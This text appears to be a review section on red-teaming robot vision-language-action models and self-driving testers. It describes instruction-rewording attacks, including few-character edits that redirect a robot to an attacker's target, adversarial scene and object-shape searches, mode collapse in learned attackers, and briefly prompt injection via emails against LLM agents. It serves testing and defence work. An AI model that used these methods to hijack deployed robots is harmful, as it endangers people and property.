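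Other studies have found that changes in wording can greatly reduce a robot's success even without a trained attacker. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 turned on a stove in every rollout when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of rollouts when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the same model's success rate by 56 percentage points. On ten LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning set, deliberately convoluted rephrasings reduced its success rate from 97% to 47%. SABER caused a smaller drop in π0.5's success rate, 16.7 points across the four suites, but it worked under an edit limit and on different tasks.

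Milder rewording has less predictable effects. Srikanth and colleagues had a language model rephrase the Goal instructions without looking for failures. Success fell from 97% to 91% for π0.5, but from 77% to 28% for GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), rewording an object's name greatly reduced success for SmolVLA and OpenVLA, while π0.5 stayed within five points of its original success. Because the effects vary this much, only a control on the same victims and tasks could show how much of SABER's effect comes from learning.

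Watts and Cui also found that these weaknesses appear mainly on tasks the model was fine-tuned on. On 18 LIBERO tasks outside the fine-tuning set, π0.5 succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted. They suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. An attacker that looks for drops in success may therefore find most of them on the tasks the robot normally performs best.

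Wu and colleagues tested whether the imitation stage was necessary. An attacker trained with GRPO alone reduced π0.5's success by 8.7 points instead of 16.7. They report this difference as 5.8 points in the text, but the figures in their results table differ by 8.0. The table also lists 88.0% success under the weaker attacker, which is not a possible score over 60 rollouts, so they may have tested the two attackers on different numbers of rollouts.

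Their explanation is that an attacker without examples to imitate rarely finds an effective edit and learns to reduce its stealth penalty instead. GRPO's arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail, and the stealth penalty is 0.02 for four of them and 0.06 for the other four. The mean score is −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the attacks with the smaller penalty receive an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Without a penalty, the group would receive the same advantages if the first four attacks had succeeded and the other four had failed. A small difference in the penalty thus affects the update as much as a real success, and the attacker learns nothing about what makes the robot fail.

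The published edit counts support this account less well than they seem to. The ablation table lists 11.8 changed characters for GRPO alone and 76.5 for the full method, but 76.5 also appears in the comparison with GPT-5-mini, where it is probably an average over all three objectives. The task-failure attacker changed only 13.0 characters on average across the six victims. The attacker trained without the imitation stage was less effective than that one, but its edits were only slightly smaller.

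### A later attack that chooses the outcome

SABER makes a robot fail but does not control what the robot does instead. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, try the harder task of making small changes to an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" so that the robot puts the bowl on the plate. The edited text must still read as the original command and may not mention the plate.

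Their method uses search guided by rollouts, not reinforcement learning, and it needs more access than SABER because it reads the victim's actions. For each camera image, the search gets the victim's actions under the original instruction and under a plain request for the attacker's target. It then favours edited instructions that produce actions closer to those for the plain request. It tests the most promising edits in full rollouts and adds the images from those rollouts to the data for the next round. Adding them matters because an edited instruction leads the robot into situations that a clean rollout would never reach.

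Puthumanaillam and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% on seven of nine VLAs in LIBERO. They count only episodes in which the victim completes both the original task and the attacker's task when plainly asked to do each. An attack succeeds if the search finds a permitted wording that makes the victim complete the attacker's task instead of the original one. For π0.5, the success rate was 97.5%, with a median of 2.6 changed characters.

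Character edits were almost useless to SABER, Wu and colleagues' attacker, yet a search that tests many candidates in each episode can redirect the robot with two or three such edits. The robot was vulnerable to these edits, but SABER has to write its attack for an unfamiliar task without trying it first. Its advantage is that, once trained, it can produce a new attack without another search.

The redirection attack also worked on a physical robot arm, whereas Wu and colleagues tested only in simulation. Puthumanaillam and colleagues traced the effect inside π0.5 and found that it came mainly from the damaged word for the destination. Restoring the internal signals for that word removed the pull towards the wrong target, while restoring those for words such as "put" or "bowl" changed little.

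Repairing the text before it reaches the robot blocks much of this attack. On Goal, spelling correction reduced the attack's success rate against π0.5 from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of approved commands reduced it to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94% of its normal performance. The second method suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but it gives up the freedom to phrase new requests, which is what makes VLAs attractive. Spelling correction would probably do less against SABER, whose trained attackers mostly substitute whole words.

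Engineers can also use rollout scores to find wordings that help a robot. Watts and Cui tested thousands of phrasings, had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, and used the rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot started. On LIBERO tasks from the fine-tuning set, this raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% without changing its weights.

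## Does a learned attacker find many kinds of failure or one kind repeatedly?

An attacker trained only to make a robot fail usually settles on one or a few attacks and repeats them, a problem called mode collapse. Even if the attacks succeed often, many variations of the same attack show a tester only one weakness.

### Why maximising reward narrows the attacker

Suppose an attacker can reword an instruction in two ways. Replacing the noun makes the robot fail 90% of the time, and adding an extra step makes it fail 60% of the time. An engineer would want to know about both weaknesses. The attacker replaces the noun with probability $p$, and its network stores this preference as the log-odds $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The average score is $0.9p+0.6(1-p)$, so the policy gradient is

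$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=0.3\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average each update makes the noun attack more likely. With a step size of 10, $p$ grows as follows:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of replacing the noun | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

After ten updates, the average score has risen from 0.75 to 0.89, and the attacker adds an extra step in fewer than 4% of its attacks. Adding a step still works as well as it did at the start. But always replacing the noun scores 0.9, more than any mixture of the two, so maximising the average score gradually eliminates the extra-step attack. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model does little to prevent this when its weight is small.

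Mode collapse can happen even if both attacks work equally well. The average gradient is then zero, but lucky and unlucky rollouts still move $p$ up or down, and nothing pulls it back to the middle. An attack that becomes rare this way gets few further chances to earn reward.

Searches without a neural network can also keep finding one kind of failure. Corso and colleagues' tree search, for example, repeatedly found the same accident.

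### DAERT and the uniform policy

Tong and colleagues designed DAERT (Diversity-Aware Embodied Red Teaming) to avoid mode collapse when rewriting instructions for VLAs. It judges choices by their value under a uniform policy, which gives every option the same probability. According to an online summary of their work, the underlying algorithm is ROVER. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed ROVER in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* to train language models on mathematics, and two of them also worked on DAERT.

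ROVER gives each possible next token $a$ a value that depends on the text $s$ written so far:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, which arrives only when the text is complete, $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible tokens. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $Q$ is the probability of success if the rest of the text were random. The model then samples tokens with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\rho)$. A lower temperature $\rho$ makes it favour tokens with high $Q$ more strongly.

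GRPO learns from attacks that the current attacker writes, so if the attacker prefers one attack, that attack appears more often in the data for the next update. ROVER instead uses the values of a fixed policy. If we treat each rewording in the earlier example as a single choice, the values stay at 0.9 and 0.6. With $\rho=0.5$, the attacker replaces the noun about 65% of the time, however long it trains.

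He, Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with three-letter sequences made from A, B, C and D. Only four of the 64 sequences earn a reward, and each starts with a different letter. Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, settled on one of the four, while ROVER found them all. Each first letter begins 16 sequences, one of which earns a reward, so all four letters have a value of 1/16 and ROVER samples them equally often. A version that always took the highest-valued letter also settled on a single sequence, so ROVER needs the random sampling to find all four.

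They also prove that taking the highest-valued token at every step leads to a correct answer if one exists. The proof assumes that the same text always earns the same reward. A robot given the same instruction can succeed once and fail the next time, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. An opening that leads to many mediocre attacks could also have a higher value than one that leads to a single excellent attack. This matters less to a tester who wants a wide range of attacks.

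Tong and colleagues report that DAERT reduced average task success from 93.33% to 5.85% in tests on π0 and OpenVLA. The online summary of their work gives those figures for π0 alone, and says success on OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 6.25%. Either way, the effect is much larger than SABER's on π0. SABER made much smaller edits, though. According to the same summary, DAERT can rewrite the whole instruction, using up to 50 words, as long as a language model rates the meaning as close enough to the original.

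The fall in the robot's success rate measures how effective the attacks are but not how varied they are, because a single pattern of wording that always worked would lower the rate just as much.

### Embodied Red Teaming

A simpler way to get varied attacks is to ask a general-purpose model for them. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o an image of the robot's surroundings and a short task name, and asked for instructions that would be hard for the robot to follow. Their method, Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), tests the instructions on the robot and puts those that caused failures into the next prompt as examples, without changing any model's weights. To keep the instructions varied, ERT generates five sets each time and uses the most diverse one.

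The 3D-Diffuser policy's success rate fell from 90% to 53% on CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and from 79% to 3% on RLBench, another benchmark. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a drinks can dropped from 76.0% to 30.8%. In the RLBench and OpenVLA tests, Karnik and colleagues used GPT-4o's first instructions, without any feedback from the robot, because those already caused so many failures. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning therefore needs to reduce success more than prompting GPT-4o does, not just below the robot's normal rate.

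Karnik and colleagues measured the variety of ERT's instructions in two ways. BLEU diversity is one minus a score for how many short word sequences two instructions share. Embedding diversity is the distance between two instructions after a language model has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ERT's instructions had higher BLEU diversity than the benchmark's own instructions or simple rephrasings of them, but about the same embedding diversity. The researchers expected the similar embedding diversity, since all the instructions describe the same tasks.

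### Does varied text mean varied strategies?

Experiments on chatbots suggest that neither measure is a reliable guide. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained three attackers with GRPO from different random seeds. The embedding diversity of each attacker's messages fell by almost the same amount, between 37% and 39%. Automated labels of the successful attacks told a different story. One attacker presented its request as fiction or a hypothetical in 79% of them, while another used four strategies for between 17% and 32% each. Nearly identical diversity scores can therefore describe one dominant strategy or four. (No person checked the labels.)

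In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained an attacker against a fixed victim. The average embedding distance between its attacks fell from 0.211 to 0.108, but a measure based on shared three-word sequences changed by no more than 4%. That measure started at 0.95 out of 1, because even similar messages seldom share exact three-word sequences. BLEU also counts shared word sequences, so it may miss the same kind of narrowing.

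The problem gets worse when the reward includes the diversity score. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes attackers that earned diversity rewards by changing letter case, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text while repeating the same strategy.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack it finds in each of many categories, using an archive with one cell per category. The search repeatedly takes a stored attack, varies it, tests the new version on the robot and determines its category. The new attack enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the attack already there. A stored attack can be replaced only by one from its own category, so a very effective attack cannot displace the others. In the earlier example, the archive would keep both the noun replacement and the extra step, no matter how long the search ran.

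Srikanth and colleagues applied this idea to instructions in a method called Q-DIG. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of instruction:

- step-by-step directions
- uncommon vocabulary
- phrasing suited to a human listener
- vague adverbs such as "carefully"
- unnecessary detail about how to act
- long-winded phrasing
- casual language
- references to senses that the robot may lack

GPT-4o rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, using an image of the scene, and a language model then judges which style the result really has. If the robot fails with probability $f$ under an instruction, the instruction scores

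$$J=f(1-f)$$

The score is the variance of the outcome, which peaks at 0.25 when the robot fails half the time. An instruction that always causes failure scores 0, the same as one that never does. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because an instruction that always fails may be absurd or may describe a different task. If the robot sometimes succeeds, the instruction must at least be compatible with the task.

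However, the score undervalues some serious weaknesses. The "hot plate" wording that Watts and Cui tested is a reasonable instruction, but π0.5 succeeded with it in only 2% of rollouts, so it would score about 0.02, or 8% of the maximum. The score is also symmetrical, so an instruction that fails 20% of the time scores the same as one that fails 80% of the time.

The table compares Q-DIG with ERT and simple rephrasing on LIBERO's Goal suite. Coverage is the share of the eight styles that appear in each method's instructions. The coverage and BLEU figures come from attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, and the last three columns show each victim's success rate.

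| Instructions | Coverage | BLEU diversity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Rephrased | 0.363 | 0.963 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 0.325 | 0.951 | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 0.972 | 0.947 | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

Q-DIG covered nearly all eight styles, while ERT covered between two and three on average. This comparison favours Q-DIG, because Q-DIG searched for exactly these styles and the other methods had no information about them. BLEU diversity barely differs among the three methods. Q-DIG and ERT were about equally damaging to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, but ERT did more damage to GR00T.

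Other evidence is more independent. Q-DIG's instructions had higher embedding diversity, and 40 participants ranked them as the most human-like on average. Some weaknesses also carried over to a real robot arm that pushed a drinks can. With four of Q-DIG's wordings, the robot succeeded 4, 7, 4 and 10 times out of ten in simulation, and 0, 8, 5 and 10 times on the real arm.

### An archive of scenes

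Q-DEG, from Zhao and colleagues, searches for scenes in which the victim robot often fails. It sorts the scenes without predefined categories. It records the victim's internal activations at the start of a rollout, compresses them to two numbers, and uses these to place the scene in a cell of a 100-by-100 grid. Scenes that the victim processes differently tend to fall into different cells.

An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposes the scenes. It draws them from a bell curve over the 25 scene settings, then shifts and reshapes the curve towards those that scored well. Q-DEG scores a scene by its failure rate $P$ over four rollouts, minus a threshold $t$ for its cell. If all four rollouts fail, it sets $P$ to zero, since the task may have become impossible. The threshold starts at zero and rises after each scene in the cell:

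$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\,\max(P,t)$$

Suppose the search keeps finding scenes in one cell, each with a failure rate of 0.75. The first scores 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh 0.26. Repeating a known failure therefore earns less each time, while a scene with the same failure rate in an empty cell still earns the full 0.75. The reward in the two-attack example does not fall with repetition, which is why it leads to collapse.

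Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures, giving each method 3,200 rollouts on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They counted scenes in which the victim failed at least once but not every time. Against π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, both methods found similar numbers of these scenes, but those from the failure-only search clustered around a few layouts. Against π0.5, the most robust of the three VLAs, Q-DEG found more scenes, and they were more varied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that varied scenes help the search reach failures that a narrower search would miss.

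Sampling every setting uniformly across its permitted range produced varied scenes, but few were usable. Of the 800 scenes tested for each model, none were usable for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. In most of the unusable scenes, the robot failed every time.

More varied scenes were not always harder. The next table gives the victims' success rates in the standard scenes and in a sample of the scenes each method found.

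| Victim | Standard scenes | Random changes near the standard | Failure-only search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG's scenes were the hardest for π0.5 but the easiest for π0-FAST.

To measure variety, Zhao and colleagues used a separate vision model to compare the scenes' opening camera images. This is a fairer test than Q-DIG's coverage, because Q-DIG does not directly optimise the image measure. But two scenes can look different and still cause the same mistake, and none of these measures shows what the robot did wrong. If a robot reached for the same wrong bowl under all eight styles of instruction, Q-DIG's archive would be full, yet it might contain only one underlying failure.

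### Choosing a remedy

The least demanding remedy is to add a diversity term to the attacker's reward, because it needs no extra rollouts. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the diversity term from an attacker of language models, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts. But the term does not guarantee different strategies. In the comparisons of *Active Attacks* (2025), PPO with a novelty reward still converged on a single category of harmful request.

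Another option is to change the objective so that the attacker chooses each attack in proportion to its reward, as in *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026). In the two-attack example, the attacker would replace the noun 60% of the time and add a step 40% of the time. This helps only with attacks the attacker has already found, and an earlier method of this type also settled on one category when *Active Attacks* tested it.

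Training several attackers from different random seeds is easy, but each one needs its own rollouts. It works best when several attacks are about equally effective, so that chance decides which one each attacker learns. It would not help in the two-attack example, where every attacker should learn the noun attack.

Changing the reward gives the tester more control over which kinds of failure the attacker finds. Shi and colleagues, for example, obtained different kinds by changing the weights of their helper terms. But the tester has to think of the kinds of failure in advance.

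An archive is the most direct way to preserve variety, but it spreads the rollouts over many categories. Srikanth and colleagues could run only 3 to 12 rounds of search because VLA rollouts take a lot of compute. Unlike a trained attacker, the search also has to start again for each new task.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker trained on many different goals. A language model generates the goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker learns to pursue whichever goal it receives, with an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier attempts. For a robot, the goals could be kinds of failure, such as dropping the object, grasping the wrong one or hitting the table. The simulator could then check whether attacks that differ in wording also cause different failures.

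## Does a learned attacker beat random and evolutionary search?

Learned attackers often beat random search when they have to make many choices in sequence, but the advantage depends heavily on the reward and on how a study counts failures. For attacks with only a few settings, there is little evidence that training one is worthwhile. Random search tries attacks drawn at random and keeps those that work, while evolutionary search repeatedly varies the best attacks found so far. Both are easier to set up than reinforcement learning. Results on robot bodies seem to justify the extra effort, since a learned attacker toppled the ANYmal quadruped every time, while random pushes never did. But a dispute about driving tests shows that flawed measurement can produce a similar gap.

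### A result that disappeared on replication

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, introduced MORLOT, a program that tests a self-driving car by changing the traffic and weather around it as it drives. They argue that conventional search suits this kind of test badly because it gets a score only after a run ends, so it cannot respond to what the car is doing. The number of possible attacks also grows exponentially with the length of the run. MORLOT can take 17 actions at each step, so five steps allow about 1.4 million sequences.

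MORLOT attacked TransFuser, a neural network that drives using camera and laser-scanner data, in the CARLA driving simulator. It controlled a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather on three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. It tried to make the car violate six requirements: stay in its lane, arrive on time, obey traffic rules, and avoid hitting the vehicle in front, the pedestrian or fixed objects such as traffic lights. Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT was significantly more effective and efficient than random search and two evolutionary searches, with a large effect size.

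Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random search in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, running each method for 20 four-hour sessions per route. They found a setting in the published code, at first undocumented, that changed how the program counted violations. With the default value, the program counted a collision for the random tester only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero, but this distance was usually still slightly above zero when the simulator's collision sensor registered a crash. MORLOT's results were unaffected because its code corrected the distance whenever the sensor registered a crash.

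The table shows the average number of violations per session.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When sensor readings counted, random search was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT and averaged 9.2 collisions per session with the vehicle in front on the left turn alone. It recorded no such collisions on any route when only distances counted.

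The replication's figures for MORLOT and distance-only random search matched the original study's, so the original advantage over random search probably came from the counting. The methods' averages differ by less than 7% on every route, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they are equally good. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the evolutionary searches, so that part of the original claim remains open.

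### Why MORLOT learned so little

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one row for each state. Each row holds an estimate of future reward for each action, and Q-learning improves these estimates when it returns to that state. MORLOT described each state with 19 numbers, including positions, speeds and the weather, and gave every exact combination its own row, so a car moving at 8.31 metres per second was in a different state from one moving at 8.32. Giamattei and colleagues found that the number of rows grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. MORLOT hardly ever returned to a known state, so it had little chance to use what it had learned.

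The rewards were also poorly designed. For most requirements, the reward was one divided by the distance to a violation, and one million for the violation itself. The reward for making the car arrive late started high and fell as the car advanced, almost regardless of what MORLOT did. The reward for breaking traffic rules was zero until the car broke one, which rarely happened.

The reward for hitting fixed objects hurt MORLOT's performance the most. MORLOT kept a separate table for each requirement and, at each step, followed the table whose requirement seemed closest to being violated. The reward for fixed objects was high on average, even though no tester made the car hit one in any session. So once MORLOT had violated the easy requirements, it spent the rest of the session trying to cause that collision.

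### Replacing the table with a neural network

Giamattei and colleagues then trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the rewards with a neural network instead of a table. The network gives similar estimates for similar states, so it can apply what it learned at 8.31 metres per second when the car is moving at 8.32. They also reduced the task to one requirement, so the attacker only had to make the car collide with the vehicle in front. They again ran 20 four-hour sessions per route.

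The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour earlier on average. Q-learning with a table still did no better than random search on any route, so simplifying the task was not enough on its own.

On the left turn, the DQN caused significantly fewer collisions than random search. It learned to steer the vehicle ahead of the victim back towards it, which shortened the distance between them and earned a steady reward but rarely led to a crash. The million-point reward for a collision had little influence because collisions were so rare.

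Random search also benefited from the layout of this route. Only four of its 17 actions changed the vehicle's steering or throttle, and these often cancelled each other out, so the vehicle mostly drove straight. It hit an obstacle directly in its path at the start of the curve and blocked the lane, and the victim drove into the vehicle.

On the other two routes, the DQN learned to crash its vehicle into obstacles on the right, leaving the vehicle's tail in the victim's lane. On all three routes, the collisions caused by the DQN and by random search exposed the same weakness, which was that TransFuser could not avoid a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane. The DQN's higher number of collisions therefore does not mean that it found more faults.

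Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision instead of closeness, describing positions relative to the victim, and letting the attacker choose whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used manoeuvres of this kind against another driving network in CARLA. In a pilot study, both of its learned testers significantly outperformed random search at making the car violate several requirements at once, so the main experiments omitted random search. This result is consistent with the three suggestions but does not show which of them matters.

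### Comparisons at equal budgets

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) compared random, evolutionary and learned attackers, giving each 4,000 test runs. They tested two driving policies in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator and repeated each comparison at least ten times. The attacker drove the only other car on a two-lane road. At each step it could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. A collision counted as a valid failure only if the attacker had left the victim enough room to react.

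They compared four attackers:

- Random search chose every action at random.
- A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, evolved complete sequences of actions before each run.
- One DQN earned a reward for any collision.
- Another DQN earned its main reward only for valid collisions.

The genetic algorithm found many more valid failures than random search. It also beat the DQN rewarded for any collision, but lost to the DQN trained to cause valid ones. Whether reinforcement learning beat evolutionary search therefore depended on its reward. Many of the first DQN's runs probably ended in collisions that did not count as valid failures.

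The advantage of learning may also grow with the difficulty of the target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compared a learned attacker with an evolutionary one on language-model agents, where an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email. Both attackers had the same small model to write attacks, the same model to judge them, and 260 queries. Evolutionary search was competitive against two small open models, but against the harder GPT-5-nano it succeeded 13.9% of the time and the learned attacker 36.57%. However, these conditions handicapped the evolutionary method, which originally used a much stronger model and 800 queries. Robots may also behave differently from these agents.

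The result can also depend on whether the budget limits runs or time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gave six methods the same amount of time to crash simulated agents. Random testing came second on two of three tasks, ahead of methods that train neural networks to guide the search, because it produces new tests quickly. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the best method found 11,945 crashes and random testing found about 8,000. Random testing's speed should help much less against a VLA, because each rollout takes far longer than choosing the next attack.

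### A stronger baseline

In the driving comparisons, the learned attackers could react to the victim, while the random and evolutionary ones could not. Some of the learned attackers' advantage may therefore come from reacting rather than from reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, a tester could train an attacker that reacts by using random search over its weights instead of over individual attacks.

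Mania and colleagues showed in 2018 how effective this kind of search can be, although they used it to train simulated robots to walk, not to attack them. Their controllers had no neural network and computed the robot's movements by multiplying its sensor readings by a matrix of weights. On a simulated humanoid, their search reached an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. It was also at least 15 times more computationally efficient than the fastest competing method.

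Even this simple method needed some tuning. The version that did not rescale the sensor readings could not train the humanoid. Results also varied greatly between random seeds. Across 100 seeds, a quarter of the humanoid training runs reached a reward of 6,000 within 13 minutes and half within 21 minutes, while the rest took longer or never reached it. Mania and colleagues note that researchers commonly compared methods on fewer than ten seeds, which is few enough for luck to affect the ranking.

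Newer forms of evolutionary search also compete with reinforcement learning at training controllers. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a control program. After about a million simulator steps each, the program reached a 70% success rate, compared with 60% for PPO.

A study that credits reinforcement learning with finding more failures should therefore include a well-tuned random search over the weights of a small attacker that reacts to the same observations as the learned one. Both should be run with many seeds. None of the driving studies above included such a baseline, so they show that a trained attacker can beat random actions or fixed plans, but not that beating them requires reinforcement learning.

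### Evolutionary search on robot arms

Several recent tests of robot arms use evolutionary search without training an attacker, including the quality-diversity searches that keep an archive of varied failures. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) searched for small scene changes that disrupt OpenVLA and its variant OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO. They rotated objects, moved a light, or moved an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, across the tabletop.

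Their search used CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), the algorithm that also proposes Q-DEG's scenes. Its steps are:

1. Draw a set of candidate settings from a bell curve. Eva-VLA draws ten.
2. Score each candidate. Eva-VLA measures how far the victim's actions differ in direction from those in the unchanged scene.
3. Move the centre of the curve to a weighted average of the candidates, with the best ones counting most.
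4. Stretch the curve along the directions in which the good candidates lay, and adjust its overall width.
5. Draw new candidates from the updated curve. Eva-VLA repeats the process up to 50 times.

For example, suppose a search for a harmful rotation starts with the curve centred on 20 degrees. If the two best candidates are 55 and 70 degrees and count equally, the new centre is 62.5 degrees. CMA-ES measures the candidates' spread from the old centre, which is 35 and 50 degrees away from them, so the curve also widens in the direction of improvement. CMA-ES uses no gradients, but Eva-VLA's score requires the victim's actions, which a strict rollout-only attacker would not have.

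The next table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. In unchanged scenes, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 4.7%.

| Change | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, CMA-ES | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 55.7% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| Light position | 38.1% | 62.6% | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| Picture position | 33.2% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 56.6% |

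CMA-ES's large apparent advantage over random search here comes from a comparison biased in its favour. The CMA-ES figures come from the best settings found after up to 500 candidates, while the random figures come from unselected settings. A fair baseline would score 500 random settings in the same way and keep the best.

Such a baseline could be hard to beat, because these attacks have few parameters. The rotation is a single angle, and the light and the picture each have two coordinates. The chance that at least one of 500 random candidates falls among the most harmful 1% of settings is $1-0.99^{500}\approx99.3\%$. Most of the gap in the table could therefore come from selecting the best candidates, which random search can also do.

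In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison on a harder search problem. They looked for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it. A vision-language model chooses several points on the object's surface, and the search moves them while the rest of the surface deforms smoothly. The search tests each shape in simulated rollouts, keeps the shapes on which the robot performs worst, and changes a random subset of their points to produce the next set. The only feedback it needs is the measured task performance.

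In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, this search reduced the robot's success rate by 76.3% relative to its original level. Random changes to the same chosen points reduced it by 65.1%, about 85% as much. Both figures are for the most harmful shape each method found, so random search also benefits from selection here. The guided search usually halved the success rate in fewer rounds.

The harmful shapes, which both searches found without a trained attacker, also lowered success rates on real robots. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two altered USB plugs, and a robot arm's success at inserting them fell from 90% with the original shape to 22.5% and 55% in 40 trials each. With an altered screwdriver, a different arm's grasping success fell from 90% to 35%.

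Evolutionary search has to rank candidates correctly, which is difficult when the robot sometimes succeeds or fails by chance. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026) addresses this by spending more evaluation time on candidates that are hard to tell apart. On four simulated problems, this version converged 24–65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed evaluation time.

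An evolutionary search can also keep returning to the same failure. *DreamTest* (2026) used a model of the environment to predict which tests would make an agent fail. On DonkeyCar, a simulated self-driving car, a genetic algorithm guided by these predictions found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 were exact repeats. Ranking candidate tests by the same predictions found 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for the genetic algorithm.

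### When training an attacker pays

Learning has its clearest advantage in attacks that unfold over time. A trained attacker can wait until a walking robot is off balance or respond when a car changes lanes, whereas a fixed plan can exploit such moments only by luck. An attacker that chooses a scene or an instruction before the rollout begins doesn't have this advantage, so learning would have to help in some other way.

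Rare failures are one such reason. If a random attack succeeds with probability $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sampled 10,000 test conditions evenly for each of two robot arms. One arm succeeded in 33.3% of its tests and the other in 74.3%, so even for the better arm, ten random tests have about a 95% chance of finding a failure. But if only one attack in 10,000 worked, the tester would need about 30,000 rollouts for the same chance.

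Guided search can do much better than random search when failures are rare, but the guidance need not come from reinforcement learning. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looked for inputs that cause large errors in world models, which predict how a scene will develop. With 64 queries, random search reached the study's error threshold in 10.9% of runs. GP-UCB, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, reached it in 40.6%, and the study's own method reached it in 54.7%. A learned attacker with a sparse reward would also struggle here, because it has nothing to learn from until its first success.

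Reuse is another reason to train an attacker, since one like that of Wu and colleagues needs no new search for each task. Suppose training costs $C$ rollouts, a separate search costs $S$ rollouts per task, and the trained attacker needs $a$ attempts per task. If both find equally good attacks, training is cheaper once the number of tasks $M$ satisfies

$$M>\frac{C}{S-a}$$

In a hypothetical example, training an attacker takes 20,000 rollouts, using it takes five per task, and searching takes 500 per task. Training then takes fewer rollouts in total than searching if there are at least 41 tasks. For a single robot doing a single task, it takes about 40 times as many.

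Search methods can also reuse experience, so a learned attacker must be used on more tasks to make up for the rollouts spent training it. *WMAttack* (2026) starts each search from attack settings that worked on similar tasks. If this halved the rollouts per search to 250, training would save rollouts overall only from the 82nd task.

When an attack has only one or two settings, a tester should start with random sampling or a regular grid. For example, testing 500 evenly spaced angles covers a half-turn in steps of about a third of a degree and also shows which angles are safe. Evolutionary search becomes more useful as the number of settings grows, because harmful combinations may then be too rare for random sampling to find.

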